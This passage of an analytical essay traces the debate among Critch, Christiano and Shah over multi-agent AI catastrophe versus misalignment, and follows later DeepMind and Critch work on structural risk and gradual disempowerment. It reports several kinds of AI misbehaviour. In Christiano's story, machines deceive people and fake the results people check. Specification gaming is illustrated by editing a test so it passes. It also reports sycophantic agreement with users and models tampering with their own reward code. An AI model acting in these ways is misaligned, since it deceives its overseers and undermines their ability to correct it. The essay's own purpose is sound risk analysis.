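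Shah summarized both stories for issue 146 of the Alignment Newsletter. In his version of the Production Web, he used the placeholder "$JOBTYPE" for the first jobs to disappear. This conveys the idea of a RAAP well, because a reader can fill in managers or engineers and the rest of the story still follows.

Shah wrote one opinion on both Critch's story and Christiano's, which seemed to him very similar and a reasonable description of one way things could go wrong. Critch had presented his mainly as a failure of coordination, and Christiano his as a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought each story was plausible largely because it involved both failures. If people eliminated either one, or made it much less severe, he thought the story would "no longer seem very plausible".

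This reading fits the details of both stories. Critch's boards cannot agree to keep their check-ins, but this does damage only because their companies drift once the check-ins stop. Christiano's machines deceive people, but rivalry between the United States and China keeps people from switching them off. The stories differ more in what people know, since Critch's boards reluctantly accept each loss of control, while Christiano's machines hide the final failure.

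Shah then asked which failure was better to work on. He thought that, for any given person, the choice mattered less than which subject interested them more. His best guess was that, all else equal, one more unit of technical research would do more good in intent alignment. His view had moved slightly towards alignment since the autumn, but he gave no new argument for it and referred readers to the debate between Critch and Christiano.

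### If both failures are necessary

Shah's reading counts against treating the Production Web as a separate kind of failure. Critch needed an example in which systems serve their own users faithfully and humanity still dies out. The Production Web is not that example if much better alignment would make the story implausible. But calling it only an alignment failure is equally misleading, since much better coordination would also prevent it.

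Another of Critch's stories, Flash War, is a better candidate for a separate kind of failure. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons and set them to retaliate automatically with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a variant, people read the alarm and fire the weapons themselves, under public orders to retaliate, with the same result. A faulty alarm is a mistake, like the travel assistant's wrong Friday, so it does not make the system misaligned in Christiano's sense. Critch pointed out that better detectors and less reliance on threats would reduce the danger. When a commenter proposed a similar war between well-meaning but incompetent AI systems, Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irrevocably hand over control to systems so bad at forecasting disaster. Such reluctance would make the war less likely, but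 the war would still not be an alignment failure. Shah did not discuss Flash War in his opinion.

If a catastrophe requires both alignment and coordination to fail, its probability is the chance that alignment fails multiplied by the chance that coordination then fails too. Suppose these are 20% and 80%, which gives 16%. Halving either one halves the total to 8%, so the need for both failures is not a reason to prioritise either field. Taking ten percentage points off the chance of alignment failure would also bring the total down to 8%, but taking ten points off the chance of coordination failure would only bring it down to 14%. Critch's belief that coordination is much more likely to fail is therefore not enough reason to work on coordination. Someone who shares it also has to show that an extra researcher can reduce that failure more easily, perhaps because so few people have tried.

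Shah's own count of people in the two areas was a reason to work on coordination, so he presumably preferred alignment because of what technical researchers can achieve. Diplomats and regulators can reduce coordination failures without much help from computer scientists, but they can do little to make a neural network honest.

The multiplication is also correct only if progress on one problem leaves the other unchanged, which nobody in the debate believed. Shulman expected honest advisers to help governments coordinate, and Kosoy suggested that people could ask aligned systems to design cooperative ones. In November, Critch had rejected that kind of delegation and argued that better alignment would leave less time to coordinate. Alignment research makes coordination either easier or harder, depending on who is right, and this could matter more than the direct effect on either failure.

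### The replies to Shah

Critch agreed that both failures made the stories plausible, and he answered Shah's point about personal interest with "Yes! +10 to this!" He complained that when he said alignment was not the most valuable field on the margin, people thought he was telling them not to work on it, when he meant only that it was not "the only game in town". He wondered whether he should simply ask people to encourage work on both.

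Christiano thought the misunderstanding was partly Critch's fault. Critch had just argued that additional deep-thinking researchers should work on bargaining and cooperation instead of making alignment cheaper or easier, which sounded a lot like advice not to work on alignment. Christiano also reminded Critch that he had made stronger claims in November. Christiano did not mind Critch suggesting other work to established researchers such as Shah or Christiano himself, but he would care much more if a researcher at CHAI told its students not to work on alignment. Christiano did not claim that alignment was the most important field, and he thought Critch would meet less resistance if he asked people to support both alignment and the work he favored.

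Following personal interest is sensible advice for someone choosing between two fields of roughly equal value. If one field were ten times as valuable per person, interest would have to make a tenfold difference to make up for it, and Shah gave no estimate of either effect. The advice is also less useful to a professor or funder, who has to decide how many places to offer in each field before anyone can follow their interests.

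Shah explained that he had objected because Critch was "saying something I believe to be false on an important topic" that many people would read, and because Shah ran a newsletter partly to help the field converge on true beliefs. He had never objected to Critch suggesting he do something else. After many conversations, he wrote, he thought Critch had convinced him that knowing which field was better on the margin was not very important, and he now felt less of an urge to argue about it. He did not say that he had changed his mind about which field was better.

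## What each did with the question from 2022 to 2026, and the evidence since

Shah went to work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he directs research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as skilled people. In November 2022 he and his colleagues published *Threat Model Literature Review*, which compares accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They classified the Production Web under a heading that combines "specification gaming" with the interaction of several systems. Specification gaming happens when a system scores well on its written objective without doing what its designers wanted, as when a programming assistant makes a test pass by editing the test. They therefore gave Critch's story a technical cause and a multi-agent route to disaster, much as Shah had read it in 2021.

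The reviewers found the story plausible because society already has similar problems without advanced AI, such as those with fossil fuel companies. They listed one weakness: commenters thought the danger would no longer be existential if single/single alignment were solved. This is an odd weakness to list in a review meant to help choose alignment projects, because a danger that alignment would remove is a reason to work on alignment. The objection weakens the story only as an example of a failure separate from misalignment.

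### What DeepMind took on

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explained how DeepMind planned to prevent AI from doing significant harm to humanity. Allan Dafoe, whose essay Shah had drawn on in 2020, was a co-author. They described four areas of risk:

- misuse, where a user tells the AI to do harm;
- misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend;
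- mistakes, where the AI does not know its actions will be harmful;
- structural risks, where the harm comes from many people, organizations or AI systems interacting, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented it.

In a footnote, they wrote that most failures of multi/multi alignment, in the ARCHES sense, would be primarily structural risks. So Shah's group classified Critch's story as misaligned AI in 2022 and the broader concern behind it as structural risk in 2025. The two labels are compatible, since the 2022 review covered only misaligned AI and the four areas overlap. But the 2025 definition does not settle the argument between Critch and Christiano. Under that definition, the Production Web counts as structural because aligning one company's AI would not stop it, whereas Christiano's point was that aligning all of the companies' AI would.

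Shah and his colleagues also said that structural harms develop slowly enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to respond. Flash War, Critch's story about automatic retaliation, happens too fast to fit this description and is closer to a mistake. They thought mistakes were most likely to cause severe harm in research on dangerous technologies and in military settings, where competition might lead commanders to deploy AI despite the risk. They suggested keeping AI out of such decisions altogether as one remedy, and noted that the leaders of the United States and China affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

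The plan addresses misuse and misalignment but leaves out mistakes and structural risks. Shah and his colleagues expected ordinary safety engineering to handle most mistakes. They considered structural risks a much bigger category, where each problem often needs its own solution and many solutions require new norms or institutions that an AI developer is poorly placed to create. This is a reason for others to work on structural risks and doesn't imply that the risks are small. They added that better alignment techniques would let governments hold companies to requirements that are hard to define precisely, as Shah had argued in a 2020 comment on Critch's post.

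Shah remained fairly optimistic about misalignment. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said the arguments for catastrophic misalignment made it plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but none showed that it would happen by default. For example, he expected companies to train models on tasks lasting a month at most, which would not obviously give a model the long-term ambitions needed to motivate a takeover of the world. He also expected researchers to foresee many of the problems and have time to work on them. He did not base his optimism on how well current models behave, because the problems that worry him arise when models become too capable for people to check.

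By June 2026 Google DeepMind was helping to fund research on interactions between agents. Its *Scaling AI Safety Research for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) announced a fund of up to $10 million, with partners including the philanthropic foundation Schmidt Sciences and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), a notice from the Israeli university Technion, gives the aim as understanding, evaluating and controlling the risks from large numbers of agents deployed by many different actors. Will Douglas Heaven reported in MIT Technology Review that Shah thinks a new class of risk arises once agents work without human oversight and take instructions from one another.

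None of these sources mentions the debate with Critch, but the fund is relevant to it. In 2020 Shah had suspected Critch of too much optimism about technical solutions to multi-agent problems, and Shah's employer, DeepMind, was now looking for some. Critch had argued that no company had a strong commercial reason to prevent harm from interactions among many firms' systems. DeepMind, which sells agents, evidently had some reason, but it shared the cost with charities and a public agency, as one would expect when the results will help its competitors just as much. The fund covers agents that communicate, negotiate and trade online, so it is little evidence of how likely Shah thinks extinction is.

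### Critch's taxonomy of responsibility

Critch kept looking for ways to describe harm that no single party causes. In *TASRA* (2023), he and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and his colleague at CHAI, sorted large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. They first ask whether one identifiable group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. If not, they call the harm "diffusion of responsibility". If so, they ask whether the group expected the technology to have a major impact, whether it expected harm, whether it intended harm, and whether it was acting for a state. The answers give five more types, including weapons, a company's willful indifference to side effects, and accidents such as a laboratory leak.

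One of their stories about diffuse responsibility is a better example than the Production Web of systems causing harm while doing what their users ask. Scientists release an algorithm that uses public information to answer questions about people, and employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm, which directs them towards the unemployed, and each arrest raises the next predicted risk. The employers and the police get the predictions they asked for, while the job applicants, who are not customers of anyone involved, are harmed.

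Their new version of the Production Web does not fix the problem that Kosoy and Christiano found in 2021. The companies now pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which their software learned by imitating human executives. The objectives still go wrong, though in a more believable way. The ending is less certain than before. People may shut the companies down and then live through decades of economic disruption, or they may fight a war against the companies, or die out before organizing a defence.

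Critch and Russell called for regulation and compared algorithms with food. Small amounts of lead in many meals can damage a population's mental health even when the lead in any single meal is undetectable. The US Food and Drug Administration exists partly to prevent this. They observed in 2023 that the United States had no comparable regulator for algorithms.

### An 85% chance of extinction

In October 2024 Critch gave much higher estimates than before in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He put the chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI at about 85%. Of this, 35 percentage points came from losing control of one of the first AGI systems, and 50 came from people surviving that stage but then gradually handing the economy over to AI. He expected most of the early risk to fall before 2030 and most of the gradual risk between 2030 and 2040,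 with the last people dying by 2050.

The two figures are for separate outcomes, so the 50 percentage points all fall within the 65% of cases where the early systems stay under control. Critch's estimates therefore imply about a 77% chance that humanity dies out even in those cases.

In 2021 Critch had put the chance of several cultures gradually giving up control at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. His 2024 categories differ by how control is lost, whereas the earlier ones differed by the number of powers involved. Even so, the gradual danger involving many parties went from at least three times as likely as the other to less than one and a half times as likely. This suggests that Critch had moved towards Shah on the relative importance of losing control of a single system, while becoming far more pessimistic than Shah about both dangers. Critch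 did not make this comparison himself.

Critch still worked mainly on the gradual danger because he thought the other danger was no longer neglected. He spent a day to a day and a half a week on keeping AI under control.

He also had a new explanation for why the gradual process would continue. He expected between 1% and 10% of people to accept AI as humanity's successor, an attitude he called "successionism". Some would want this for ideological reasons, and others would care more about their own goals or group than about whether humanity survived. His impression from conversations with hundreds of colleagues was that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already felt this way. He did not report a survey.

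Readers had asked in 2021 why faithful systems would let everyone die. Successionism is a direct answer, because the systems would be faithful to owners who did not mind. But this is a different kind of failure from the Production Web, which was supposed to need no villains. Under Critch and Russell's scheme, a group that knowingly accepts everyone's death for the sake of its goals is guilty of at least willful indifference.

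It also requires a small minority to defeat everybody else. For successionists to go from 10% of the economy to half, their part of it would have to grow nine times as much as the rest. Starting from 1%, it would have to grow 99 times as much. Over ten years, that means outgrowing the rest by a factor of about 1.25 every year in the first case and about 1.6 in the second. For this to happen through competition alone, careful companies would have to be at a very large disadvantage, and Christiano and Critch had disagreed in 2021 about whether they would be. Successionists could need a smaller advantage if they already ran the most important companies or if other people kept buying from them.

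A reader of the post objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who strongly oppose extinction. The reader saw the hard part as getting them to agree that the danger is real and that a particular policy would prevent it, and argued that AI could help with both. This objection is close to Shulman's argument about honest advisers. It is especially strong against a process that takes ten years or more, because people would have that long to use the advice.

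Critch proposed a commercial remedy based on a distinction between a "machine economy" of industries such as mining, construction and freight, which can build and maintain machines, and a "human economy" of industries such as healthcare, farming and education, which machines do not need. He hoped that profitable companies in the human economy would lobby for rules that keep people alive, and he founded a healthcare company with Jaan Tallinn and Nick Hay. When a reader asked how people could keep such rules in place without any power to enforce them, Critch agreed that they would need to retain some economic or political power. The plan's weak point is that it depends on the purchasing power it is meant to protect, since healthcare companies can lobby for people only while people can pay for healthcare.

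### Losing control without misaligned systems

In 2025, Krueger, Critch's co-author on ARCHES, and colleagues made a fuller argument about a risk they called gradual disempowerment. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, summarized it as humanity slowly losing control of the large systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture.

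The argument is that those systems serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that lives on oil revenue can ignore its citizens more easily than one that lives on their taxes. If AI replaces people in all these roles, every government could ignore its citizens as easily as the oil state can. People's loss of influence in one area would also reduce their influence in others, since companies that no longer need workers can spend their money lobbying governments that no longer need voters' taxes. Krueger and his colleagues concluded that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. They thought the process could end in human extinction because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources.

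This argument explains how most people could lose their influence while every AI system obeyed its owner, but it explains extinction less well. The owners are human too, and a faithful assistant would warn them when the process began to threaten their lives. Extinction would then require that the owners be unable to coordinate a stop, as in the Production Web, or unwilling to stop, as Critch had suggested in 2024. The argument is also strongest if people fail to act early, while companies and governments still need them.

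Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told a story that avoids the difficulty by giving the machines no owners. Household robots become common from 2027, and many people come to see them as friends. Some countries grant them legal rights and ban owning them. Robots then join the workforce as legal persons and run for office, until people are a small minority of consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. Nobody in the story intends to kill everyone, although the robots kill some people who resort to violence.

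Intent alignment cannot prevent this, since the robots have no users whose intentions they could follow. But the story requires people to voluntarily give up control over machines that outnumber them, and the machines to care too little about people to leave them enough farmland. Critch and Tsimerman presented it as a possibility and gave no probability. They classified another of their stories, in which automated drone fleets escalate border clashes into a world war, as intentional killing by states, because the states meant the drones to kill. Flash War would probably belong in that category too, which shows how much these classifications depend on the question they start with.

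### Do companies solve intent alignment?

Critch would leave intent alignment to companies because, he argued, customers would not pay for products that misread them. But customers may prefer a product that flatters them. Shah and colleagues described an experiment in which users asked an AI model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it. The model's verdict matched the user's view 80% of the time. They suggested that training could have caused this, if the people rating the model's answers had preferred those that agreed with them. A company that trains its products to satisfy people could therefore make those products less faithful.

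A second experiment that Shah and colleagues described is closer to the failure in Christiano's 2021 story, where machines fake the results that people check. Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained AI models in settings that allowed minor specification gaming, such as flattering users. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change the reward function that scored their behaviour during training.

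The experiment suggests that training which rewards small faults, such as flattery, can lead to more serious ones. That supports the doubts Krueger and Shah had in 2020 about leaving the problem to the market, but the study came from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, so at least one company had enough incentive to look for the problem. Occasional tampering in an experiment also does not show that products on sale behave this way, let alone that a model would let its owners die.

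### Do institutions cope?

The flash crash of 2010 remains a useful example of how systems that each serve their owner can collectively harm people. Critch and Russell pointed out that trading algorithms from many companies wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, and that people were then able to reverse the damage. The crash shows that such harm can arrive faster than anyone can react. Institutions could recover because the loss was financial and people still controlled the exchanges. The destruction of farmland or oxygen would not be reversible in the same way.

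Governments have since shown that they can act against an AI company before a disaster. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the chatbot and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

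This is some evidence for Shah's view that governments would intervene, and against any version of the Production Web in which they cannot stop a company at all. But it was one government acting against one company over privacy, and people could do without a chatbot for a few weeks. In Critch's story, governments have to act after people have come to depend on the companies for food and power, and a country that acts alone loses business to countries that don't act.
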